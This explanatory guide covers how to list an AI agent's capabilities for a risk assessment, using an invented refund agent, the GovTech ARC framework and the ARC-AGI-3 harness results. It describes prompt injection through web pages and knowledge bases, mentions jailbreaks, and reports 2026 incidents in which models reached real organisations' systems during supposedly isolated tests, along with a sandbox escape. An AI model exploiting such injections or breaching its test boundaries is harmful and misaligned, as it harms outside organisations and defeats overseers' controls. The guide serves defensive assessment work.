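# Scoping an AI system's capabilities for a risk assessment

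## What a capability is and where scoping fits in a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a structured way to work out what harm something could cause, how likely and how serious that harm would be, and what to do about it. Railways, chemical plants and hospitals have long used them, and organisations now use them for AI systems too. Assessors have to list what a system can do before they can ask what might go wrong with it. The list is short for a machine with one purpose, but software that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can write, plan and operate other software) can do far more, including things nobody designed it for.

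Scoping is the work of making that list, and the written result is a capability inventory. Two kinds of organisation need one. The first deploys AI agents, which take actions with tools as well as answering questions. The second develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

The refund agent is an invented system that a retailer uses for customer service. It has eight functions, and each depends on something the retailer has connected to it or allowed it to do.

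| Function | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| Chats with customers | A chat window on the retailer's website |
| Reads and updates orders | Read and write access to the order database |
| Issues refunds of up to $200 | A payment permission with a $200 ceiling |
| Sends email from the company's address | An account on the company's mail server |
| Searches the web | An internet connection and a search tool |
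| Runs Python code to produce reports | A Python interpreter |
| Files tickets | Access to an internal API, an interface through which programs exchange requests |
| Resets customers' passwords, in about 1 session in 5,000 | Permission to change customers' login details |

### Capability, function, affordance and propensity

A *capability* is something a system can do in a given configuration, even if nobody intends it or it rarely happens. For example, the refund agent can move the company's money. A *function* is a particular thing the system does or can be made to do, such as issuing a refund. Assessors sort functions into capability categories. *Elements of agentic systems*, a reference page from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lists refunds under "Business Transactions".

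An *affordance* is a feature of the system's surroundings that makes an action possible. Everything in the right-hand column of the table is an affordance, including the payment permission. A *propensity* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from the ability to do so. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which usually declined requests for harmful content. It could still produce such content, as users showed with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's training to refuse.

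The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers of general-purpose models to look for sources of risk beyond capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a model's tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) as an example of a propensity, and its access to tools as an example of an affordance. A system's low propensity to use a capability is no reason to leave that capability out of the inventory, because how often a system does something affects the likelihood of harm, which the assessor estimates later.

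### From the inventory to residual risk

Risk assessments follow much the same order in most fields. *Risk management process by life cycle phase*, a James Cook University teaching text that follows the international standard ISO 31000, starts with the organisation's context, then covers identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a more specific sequence for AI agents, GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework.

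A team using it first lists the system's capabilities, then consults a risk register, the organisation's reference list of risks, each tied to its source and to recommended controls. An entry gives the part of the system where the risk arises, how the failure happens (the agent errs, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks down) and the resulting hazard, such as a data breach. For example, one entry covers malicious websites that plant instructions for an agent to follow, an attack called prompt injection. The register links this entry to the capability of searching the internet.

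Next, the team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. For a hypothetical research assistant, Khoo and colleagues give the malicious-website risk 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent can do damage well outside the system, and 5 for likelihood, because real cases exist and the attacker needs no access to the system. The organisation has set a relevance threshold, the minimum scores at which controls become mandatory. Here it is 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so controls for this risk are mandatory. The risk of a compromised language model scores 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, so controls for it are not.

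Controls come next. Against malicious websites, the register recommends a filter that detects planted instructions, a step that cleans web content before the model reads it, and a structured search interface in place of copying whole pages. The risk that remains after these controls is called the residual risk, and an organisation that finds it unacceptable must do more.

Suppose the refund agent's assessor forgets web search, perhaps because everyone at the retailer thinks of the agent as a chat tool. Nobody then looks up or scores the malicious-website entry. A cautious threshold doesn't help, because it applies only to risks that have been scored. The team installs no filter, and its estimate of residual risk is too low. The omission also hides interactions between capabilities, which Khoo and colleagues point out are a source of some residual risk. For example, a planted instruction is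 a much bigger problem for an agent that can also pay out money. A reviewer could at least dispute the recorded score and reason for the compromised-model risk, but there is no such record for the risk the assessor forgot.

An assessment can still catch some risks when a team overlooks a capability. The ARC framework also covers risks that arise from an agent's components and design, which apply to every agent, so the team would still ask whether the refund agent's permissions are too broad. Khoo and colleagues also recommend that a central team audit what developers declare. Repeating the process is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In the European Code's cycle, as AI Frontiers describes it, developers identify, analyse and mitigate risks, repeating these steps until the risk levels are acceptable, but a risk that nobody has identified gives them no reason to continue. These conclusions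 follow from how the steps fit together. Khoo and colleagues report no empirical evaluation of their framework so far, so nobody has measured how much a missing entry weakens an assessment in practice.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In the ARC framework, capabilities are "actions that the agentic system can autonomously execute" with the tools and resources it has. Capabilities belong to the whole system, so if the retailer withdraws the payment permission, the refund agent loses the capability to pay refunds, even though its language model has not changed.

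Frontier developers usually ask what the model can do when tested at its best. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that machine-learning practitioners roughly take a model to be capable of a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. Testers look for those conditions by varying prompts, settings and tools, which is called elicitation.

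The two uses suit different assessors. A retailer decides what its agent connects to and wants to know what the agent could do as currently set up. A developer releases a model to customers who will attach their own tools, so it has to consider the most that any of them could get the model to do.

Sharkey and colleagues connect the two by distinguishing three kinds of capability. A system's *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, and its *contextual* capabilities are what it could do now with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability but not the contextual one. *Reachable* capabilities fall in between and include whatever the system could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online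 calculator.

The model behind the refund agent can very likely write a convincing fraudulent email, and could before the retailer bought it, so testing for that is the developer's job. Once the retailer gives it a mail account, the system can send such an email from a genuine company address, and the retailer's inventory needs to cover that. Reachable capabilities are the easiest to miss because no single row of the table lists them. For example, an agent with web search and a Python interpreter can probably do many things its owner never set it up to do.

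These works use "affordance" differently, which can confuse readers. Khoo and colleagues count an agent's own components and design, including the language model, as affordances. Sharkey and colleagues use the word only for resources and opportunities in the environment. Their usage is easier for an assessor who wants to separate the model's own contribution from what the organisation has given it.

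### When a model has a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin begin by explaining why a model's success on one task, tried once, isn't enough to show that it has an ability. Their example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so showing an ability takes reliable success. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill, so competence can differ from performance. And if he gets every vase right because he has memorised the labels, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

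The last problem is common in language models. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case in BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three crude rules of thumb largely explained the scores, and that performance fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

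Their own proposal is that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". More exactly, a model *M* is able to do a task *X* if and only if there is some set of background conditions (the prompt, the sampling settings, the surrounding software) in which the following holds reliably across test questions:

*If the best explanation of M's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then M succeeds at X.*

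"Trying" is shorthand for the first half of that conditional and doesn't imply will or consciousness. Testers can check for it by changing the input. If they replace 23 with 24, a model that is adding should change its answer. If they instead ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", its answer should stay the same. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check, and a model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

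To evaluate a model, testers put many questions to it under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and measure the success rate among the rest. This rate can differ greatly from the raw score. If a model declines 90 of 100 requests and succeeds at 9 of the other 10, its raw score is 9 per cent, but it succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. Ten attempts are weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against firm conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Still, the example shows why a refusal is mostly evidence about propensity. On their account, training models to refuse harmful requests generally changes how often they try, but has little effect on how often they succeed when they do try.

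The account has difficulties, several of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. If training left the model unable to be prompted into even trying a task, the conditional might still be true, but most people would say that the model had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin point to an amendment from the philosophical literature that would deal with this. The input-changing test also fails for tasks such as translation, where any change to the input changes the task. Finally, behaviour alone may not be enough to determine which explanation of an output is best.

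A risk assessor has much less reason than a philosopher to disregard success by coincidence. A model that recites dangerous instructions from memory may lack any general ability to devise them, but the person who asked now has the instructions. Harding and Sharadin allow that a model can have an ability specific to one deployment while lacking the general one, and they note that for some harmful outputs a single occurrence may be cause for concern. An assessor can therefore use their account to add back capabilities that weak tests missed, but should be cautious about using it to rule any out.

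### Reading a failed test

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, but it may also not have attempted the task, or have attempted it under poor conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds other possible causes for a single failed item, such as ambiguous wording, chance variation in the model's output, or a scoring program that misread the answer. It proposes looking for stable patterns across groups of similar items. This deals with noise, but it doesn't correct for a bad prompt used on every item. Harding and Sharadin list several changes that have raised models' scores without changing the model itself, including worked examples in the prompt, instructions to reason step by step, and a different way of splitting text into units.

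Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show a capability, provided that the model was really doing the task. To show that a capability is absent, testers would have to rule out every set of conditions, and they can never try them all. A negative result shows only that the capability did not appear under the conditions tried, so the inventory should record those conditions. How widely testers should search remains unsettled. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) say in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that it is unclear how to evaluate AI systems both comprehensively and reliably.

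Organisations that deploy agents can be somewhat more confident about what those agents can do, because they can inspect affordances directly. If the refund agent had no payment permission, and no way of getting one, no prompt could make it pay a refund. A content filter gives much less assurance. Harding and Sharadin describe a perfect filter as masking an ability that the model still has, and they add that real filters are imperfect. Assessors also usually identify a risk before they examine existing controls, as in *Risk Management Process*, guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales. A capability behind a filter therefore stays in the inventory, and the filter is recorded as a control that someone will have to test.

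## Deciding which system is being assessed, and when to assess it again

A system's capabilities depend on its configuration, so assessors have to decide which configuration they are assessing before they list its capabilities. They record it in a system boundary, a statement of which model, software, tools, permissions and settings the assessment covers. Without one, two people can list different capabilities for the refund agent and both be right, because one might be assessing the agent on the public website and the other a copy that the IT department uses for testing.

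### The model and the software around it

The statement starts with the model version. A product name is rarely precise enough, because a company can run the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company runs its cybersecurity evaluations without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) that accompany its public releases, although the models keep their safety training. For some other tests, it uses "helpful-only" versions. A retailer that buys its model from a vendor needs to record a dated version if the vendor can update the model under the same name.

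The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, determines what the model receives at each step, how much of its earlier work it keeps, and what happens to its output. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model, as a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. It comes from ARC Prize, an organisation unconnected with GovTech's ARC framework. Scores depend on whether the model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

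ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models and which let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condensed long conversations (compaction).

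| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but that explains little of the gap, which is still 36 percentage points when both harnesses are set to maximum effort. Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum. Within the Standard harness, it scored half as much at low effort as at "none", so someone who had tested one or two settings could not have predicted the rest.

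OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI sells and recommends the interface that provides these settings, so it has an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support the same conclusion.

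ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A retailer needs a result from the harness it runs, which may resemble neither, while a developer should go by the higher score. The gap between the two scores may be much smaller on other tasks, because these games depend heavily on remembering what one has just learnt, and the harnesses changed how well models could do that.

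Scores are also quoted without the configuration that produced them. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's score of 99.9 per cent spread alongside a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. An inventory should therefore include the harness in the test conditions it records.

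### Tools, permissions and network access

Listing the tools is harder when one of them runs code, because the model can use it to write more tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a more advanced harness with an isolated workspace for running programs, where the model wrote its own tools for each game. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, dealing with guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize regards those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The retailer gave the refund agent a Python interpreter to produce reports, but that purpose doesn't limit what the interpreter can do. The boundary statement should therefore record which files the interpreter can open and which program libraries it can load.

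Permissions need their own entries because risk scores depend on them. GovTech's *For AI Developers* gives the example of a fact-checking system that can search an internal knowledge base. It lists file and data management among the system's capabilities, but gives the risk of overwriting or deleting records the lowest possible score, 1 for impact and 1 for likelihood, because the system has read-only access. That score is reasonable, but if an administrator later grants write access so that the system can correct outdated records, the score will be much too low even though the capability category hasn't changed.

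For network access, the statement should list whether each component can open an outside connection, and to where. An entry of "web search: yes" for the refund agent covers only one route to the internet. The mail account is another, and the Python interpreter may be a third.

### Systems made of several agents

Many systems divide their work among several agents with different tools. GovTech applies its system-level definition to these systems too, so a capability that one agent has counts as a capability of the whole system. For example, only one of the six agents in its fact-checker searches the web, but the whole system counts as having internet access and therefore carries the risk from malicious websites.

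The rule makes sense because agents pass their work to one another. Text an attacker plants on a web page enters through the search agent, but it can do its damage in the agent that weighs the evidence, which never visited the page. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply similar reasoning to risk ratings. Their framework, which shares its initials with GovTech's, sorts systems into three risk tiers and gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it.

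The rule can make a system look riskier than it is. If one agent reads web pages and another pays refunds, the system still has both capabilities under the rule, even with a dependable barrier between the agents. This is tolerable because the team can count the barrier as a control later, as it would a content filter.

The rule also makes it important to decide which agents are part of the system. The refund agent files tickets. If employees read them, the system ends with that agent. If a second agent reads them and changes stock records without anyone checking, the retailer should treat the two agents as one system and list the capabilities of both. A practical test is whether one agent's output can make another act before a person has looked at it.

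### Users, and use inside the organisation

The same software can carry different risks for different users. GovTech gives its fact-checker low scores for offensive or controversial content partly because the tool is largely for internal use, so opening it to the public would undermine those scores. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), Australian government policy applies to an agency's use of AI if, among other criteria, the public may interact with the system directly without human review.

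The assessment should also cover systems the public can't reach, because developers run models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent AI evaluation organisation, quotes OpenAI's rule that a model with a "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes wider monitoring of the company's internal use of agents, and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

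A retailer also has internal uses. If a developer tests changes on a copy of the refund agent that is connected to the real payment system, that copy can pay out real money, so it belongs inside the assessment's boundary or in a separate assessment.

### When the written boundary is false

A boundary statement can be wrong even when it is clear and complete. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The same outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environment in all three cases.

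Anthropic has published the fullest account. It had told the models in its prompts that the setting was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. In July, Anthropic found that models had gained access to three organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in the first review because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

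Meta said an error by its testing partner had given one of its models unintended internet access, Reuters (2026) reported in August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular said the model was not supposed to have internet access in that test but did.

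The assessors had also assumed that the company named in one exercise did not exist. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers usually check invented names against real companies and websites, but in this case they missed a little-known domain with the same name. The shared name would have been harmless if the network had been closed.

Anthropic's July statement attributes the open connection to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular, which have different remedies. To avoid misunderstandings about a test environment, two organisations need to write down its settings and agree on them, as Irregular now plans to do with its customers. The machines may still not match the agreed settings, and only testing them will reveal this. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and now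 wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks that prompts state which systems are in scope, which none of the prompts in the four incidents did.

Watching for problems during a test is a poor substitute for checking beforehand whether the test environment can reach the internet. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs were already full of simulated attacks. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have given a result that was far easier to interpret.

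That simple check would not catch every false boundary. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In that case a barrier existed but failed, whereas Irregular stressed that its own case was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). To find hidden flaws, Anthropic recommends a harder test, in which the model itself tries to get out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

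These accounts come from companies with a stake in how the incidents are explained, and Anthropic has changed its explanation once. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning and recklessness were also at fault, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Whatever METR concludes about the models, the tests lacked the isolation they depended on. An assessor working from Anthropic's prompts would have left internet access off the inventory and had no reason to consider harm to outsiders.

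### What should reopen the scope

An accurate system boundary may be out of date within months. Liu and colleagues tell users of the TrustX framework to reassess after any change in a system's capabilities, tooling or deployment context. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to revise their assessment answers when data sources, functionality, user groups or other parts of a project change.

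One of the TrustX triggers, a change in the system's capabilities, is hard to use because a team usually learns of such a change by assessing the system. A new tool, a new model version, a wider permission, an additional data source and a new group of users are better triggers because whoever makes the change knows about it. Each should reopen the scope, as should a change of harness or memory settings, given the ARC-AGI-3 results. Some laws also require an assessment before a service launches a new function.

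Frontier developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on dangerous capabilities, tend to tie evaluations to stages in the model's life, whereas the TrustX triggers follow changes to the system built around the model. METR found that nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025 address when or how often to evaluate, and that the typical times are during training, before deployment and after it. Some of those policies have changed since, including Anthropic's.

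Neither approach can replace the other. A developer that tests thoroughly before release will not know that a retailer has since connected the model to a payment system. The retailer will know, but it cannot test a model during training and depends on the developer to do so. Both approaches can miss the effect of a new harness, which can raise performance after the developer's pre-release tests are over, without any change to the model. Evaluation after deployment can catch this if the testers try the newer harnesses.

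A change can alter what a system can do without altering its overall risk rating, so an unchanged rating does not justify skipping reassessment. In the TrustX framework, a system belongs to the highest tier if it scores "high" on any one of twelve dimensions. Authority to carry out full transactions scores high, and so does access to third-party systems. The refund agent probably scores high on both, so adding a tool could not raise its tier and withdrawing the payment permission might not lower it, but either change would alter the list of things it can do.

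A team can reopen the scope without starting again if it has written down the reason for each score, as GovTech does for the fact-checker. It can then find the scores that relied on whatever has changed. For example, adding write access would affect scores that relied on the system being "read-only", and a public launch would affect scores that relied on "internal use". The team also has to consider how the new element interacts with the old ones.

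Some changes happen without anyone in the organisation deciding on them. A vendor may update a model, or a stranger may register a web domain that matches an invented name. Because of the domain risk, Irregular now intends to recheck its test environments before each run. A deployed agent has no separate runs before which to check, so its owner needs to schedule regular checks that the statement still holds.

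### A boundary statement for the refund agent

The retailer's statement can fit on a page. For each part of the system, it lists what the assessment covers and which change would require reopening the assessment.

| Part of the system | What the assessment covers | What reopens the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version of the vendor's model | Any other version, even under the same name |
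| Surrounding software | The current instructions to the model, content filter and memory settings | A change to any of these |
| Tools | Website chat, order database, payments, company email, web search, Python, ticket API, password reset | A new tool, or a new operation in an existing one |
| Permissions | Reading and updating orders, refunds of up to $200, changing customers' login details | A higher ceiling or wider access |
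| Data sources | Customers' messages, order records, web pages that a search returns | A new source, such as suppliers' invoices |
| Network access | Web search and outgoing email; no outside connection from the Python interpreter | A new connection, or a test that contradicts this entry |
| Users | Customers on the public website | A new group, such as wholesale buyers |
| Internal use | A staff test copy with the same tools and permissions | Staff using the copy for other work |
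| Outside the boundary | The employees who handle tickets | Another agent taking over the tickets |

Several of these entries need testing. To check the Python entry, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from the interpreter. If the attempt succeeds, the statement has to say that the interpreter has internet access, and the inventory has to include any capabilities that this access adds, until someone closes the connection and repeats the test. The refund ceiling also needs to be tested, by attempting a $201 refund in a copy of the system that moves no real money.

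Instructions to the model belong in the row for surrounding software. If the retailer tells the agent never to refund more than $50 without asking a manager, the agent's permissions still allow refunds of up to $200, so the assessor should use $200. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its new guidance for testers, where it asks them to write "You should not access the internet" in a prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The first is still a valid instruction if the network turns out to be open.

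Finally, the retailer dates the statement and attaches it to the inventory. Anyone who later finds a capability missing from the inventory can tell whether the assessor overlooked it or the system has changed since.

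## Building the list of capabilities

Once the boundary statement has defined which model, tools and permissions are under assessment, the assessor can list what the system can do with them. The assessor can start from the system's functions and tools, a taxonomy (a fixed set of capability categories), the harms the organisation wants to avoid, or vendor documents. Each starting point tends to miss capabilities that another would find.

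### From functions and tools upward

GovTech tells developers that the easiest way to identify capabilities is to list the functions a system performs and compare them with a taxonomy. Developers already know most of the functions, so the list is quick to write. But people tend to list what they built a system to do, and may leave out other things it can do. A developer may well write only "produces reports" for the refund agent's Python interpreter, which can also run other code.

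Starting from the tools corrects some of this, provided the assessor examines what each one can do. Khoo and colleagues give the example of GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Its connection for AI agents lets a model save changes to a project as well as read changes that other people propose, so "GitHub" alone is too vague an entry. The assessor needs to list operations, the single actions that a tool permits. For the refund agent's order database, "updates orders" is too broad, because the operations might include changing a delivery address, which would let the agent redirect a parcel, and marking an order as returned.

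*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a more systematic approach. It divides an agent's work into a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and reflecting on it. For each phase, the team uses the system's code, configuration and documentation to list the tools, interfaces and other resources the agent can reach. If there are several agents, the list also covers the messages they exchange and the resources they share.

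Dividing the agent's loop into phases could be useful because most tool lists concentrate on the acting phase. In the observing phase, the refund agent reads customers' messages, order records and web pages, and an attacker could plant instructions in any of them. In the reflecting phase, anything it keeps in memory may affect what it does later. In their example, Khan and colleagues link each of a healthcare agent's six capabilities to a risk, such as access to patient records to the leaking of identifiable data. But they don't say which phase each capability belongs to, so readers can't tell whether using the loop turned up anything that a plain list of tools would have missed.

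In finance, Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) break an agent's workflow into components, each with a specified set of actions and explicit authority and constraints. They call these components capabilities, a narrower sense of the word than the one used here. Writing down the authority is useful because somebody then has to decide who allowed the refund agent to pay out $200. But a specification describes only what a component is supposed to do, and Szpruch and colleagues note that many serious failures, such as skipped approvals and unsafe tool use, emerge only while the system is running. The inventory therefore also has to include what a component could do outside its specification.

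### Function lists in aviation

Aviation engineers have long used functional hazard assessment, in which they list what an aircraft has to do, ask how each function could fail in each phase of flight, and classify the effects by severity. The example functions in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* include controlling thrust, controlling the flight path and determining orientation. The phase matters because it can determine whether an event is harmless or disastrous. For example, deploying a thrust reverser slows an aircraft on the runway but is a serious hazard in the air.

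*Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), an aviation safety manual, calls a description of the system's high-level functions the "essential pre-requisite" for the procedure. *FHA Initiation*, a chapter of the same manual, also requires a description of the system's purpose, its boundaries, how people will use it, and the relationships between its functions. AI assessors could usefully describe these relationships too, because a list of separate functions doesn't show how one can affect another.

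Getting the list right is harder than the manual's wording suggests. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues explain that the results of a functional hazard assessment determine an aircraft's safety requirements. If the assessment is poor, engineers may test rigorously against the wrong requirements and end up with an unsafe aircraft. The industry's main guidelines, ARP 4761A, specify which columns the table must have but offer very little advice on how to identify functions. Mbaye and colleagues report that the functions often vary with the expert who does the analysis. They expect more difficulty with new kinds of aircraft, such as a drone that might watch a wildfire on one flight and deliver supplies on the next.

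A complete list of capabilities is harder to get for an AI agent than for an airliner. An airliner's designers decide what its controls are for, and the function list comes out of that work. Nobody designed most of what a language model can do, so an assessor has to work without a complete specification.

### From a taxonomy downward

An assessor who works through a taxonomy has to consider categories that nobody on the team had in mind. GovTech's ARC framework sorts capabilities into three groups. The table lists the 13 categories from the December 2025 version of Khoo and colleagues' paper.

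| Group | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | How the system plans and directs its work | Planning and Goal Management; Agent Delegation; Tool Use |
| Interaction | How it exchanges information with people and other systems | Natural Language Communication; Multimodal Understanding and Generation; Official Communication; Business Transactions; Internet and Search Access; Computer Use; Other Programmatic Interfaces |
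| Operational | How it acts within its own operating environment | Code Execution; File and Data Management; System Management |

Some of the names are narrower or broader than they sound. Official Communication applies only when the system sends messages on the organisation's behalf without a person reviewing them. Computer Use means operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. System Management includes handling login details and access rights, as well as configuring servers.

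The later website has 12 categories, because GovTech merged Natural Language Communication into Multimodal Understanding and Generation. The draft risk register in the December paper already uses the merged category and lists risks such as false or offensive statements under it, so a team that recorded a text-only chatbot under Natural Language Communication would find no entries if it searched the register for that label.

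Khoo and colleagues classify by capability rather than by tool because tools are too numerous, change too fast, and can carry much the same risk as one another. For example, they name four products that let an agent search the web, all with a similar danger from malicious websites. Separate rules for each product would be repetitive and soon out of date. This is a good argument for using categories to look up risks, but categories hide differences that matter for scoring. The ability to issue refunds falls under Business Transactions whether the limit is $200 or $200,000. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines a capability as an action together with the tool or resource that enables it. The inventory can follow that definition by recording the tool and its limits next to the category.

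Khoo and colleagues also argue that counting capabilities lets an organisation give more scrutiny to systems that can do more. Their hypothetical research assistant has three capabilities and 10 risks that need controls, while Vibe Coder, a hypothetical agent that builds web apps, has seven capabilities and 25 such risks. The risk totals aren't directly comparable because, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge, the company behind Vibe Coder has a lower relevance threshold. A count is also a crude guide, since an agent whose only capability is paying out large sums could easily be more dangerous than either system.

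The last reason is that people without technical training can understand risks that come from actions. A shop manager can say whether an agent should pay refunds, but may be unable to judge a list of database permissions. The manager may also know of uses that the developers have never seen, which can make the list more complete.

GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests adding subcategories to the taxonomy where the law or the risks require finer distinctions. A hospital might separate messages to patients from support for clinical decisions, and a bank might separate trading in shares, bonds and currencies. But *For Governance Teams* advises organisations to keep every original category, even those that seem irrelevant, because future teams may need them. Keeping an unused category takes almost no effort. If the retailer deleted Computer Use because none of its agents operated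 a screen, a team that built such an agent a year later would have no reminder to report it. This omission is more likely if developers fill in the assessment from dropdown menus, which GovTech Singapore recommends for speed, because they can select only what the menu contains.

That advice concerns the organisation's taxonomy, but the same habit is useful for a single system. If a category doesn't apply, the assessor can write "none" and give the reason, because a blank leaves a reviewer unsure whether anyone considered the category.

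### The fact-checking example

GovTech's worked example combines these two routes. Its fact-checker has six agents. A Planner coordinates the work, an Answer Decomposer breaks a statement into separate claims, and a Check-worthy Assessor decides which claims need checking. A Web Searcher and an Internal KB Searcher, which queries an internal knowledge base, collect evidence, and an Evidence Assessor reaches a verdict. GovTech compares the agents' tasks with the taxonomy and identifies six capabilities. The number of capabilities matches the number of agents only by coincidence, because one agent can contribute to several capabilities and one capability can involve several agents.

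| Capability | Agents involved | Risks scored | Risks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and Problem-Solving | Answer Decomposer, Check-worthy Assessor, Evidence Assessor | 2 | 0 |
| Planning and Goal Management | Planner | 2 | 0 |
| Tool Use and Delegation | Evidence Assessor | 2 | 0 |
| Natural Language Communication | All six | 6 | 1 |
| Internet and Search Access | Web Searcher | 2 | 2 |
| File and Data Management | Internal KB Searcher | 4 | 1 |

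GovTech kept a risk if it scored above 3 for both impact and likelihood. Two risks that apply to all agents also passed, which brought the total to six.

GovTech includes File and Data Management in its list of the fact-checker's capabilities, even though the fact-checker has read-only access. The deletion risk therefore scores only 1 by 1, but the category also includes a risk that read-only access doesn't reduce. If users can contribute to the knowledge base, one of them could plant instructions there for the agents to read. GovTech scores this risk 4 by 4 and keeps it. A team that left out the category because the system can't delete anything would have missed this risk too.

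It is therefore safer to include a capability first and discount its risks afterwards. The extra work is modest. GovTech scored 18 risks from capabilities and set aside 14 of them, explaining each in a sentence or two.

Two of the labels in the example come from an earlier edition of the taxonomy. GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks*, a page from that edition, lists overthinking as a risk of Reasoning and Problem-Solving. Later editions don't have that category, and they split the Tool Use and Delegation category in two. If the example is used as a template with the current register, some rows won't match, so an inventory should identify the edition it follows.

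### Backward from harms

To find risks that its list leaves out, GovTech also suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. This works only for capabilities already on the assessor's list of capabilities, but the assessor can reverse the question by choosing a bad outcome and asking which of the system's functions could cause it.

Suppose the retailer fears that thieves will use the refund agent to get goods without paying. The obvious way is through refunds, but a thief might also persuade the agent to change the delivery address on someone else's order, or to mark an order as returned when it wasn't. Both actions depend on the permission to update orders, which looked like routine administration on the function list. The inventory should now include the agent's ability to redirect goods and to create the conditions for a refund.

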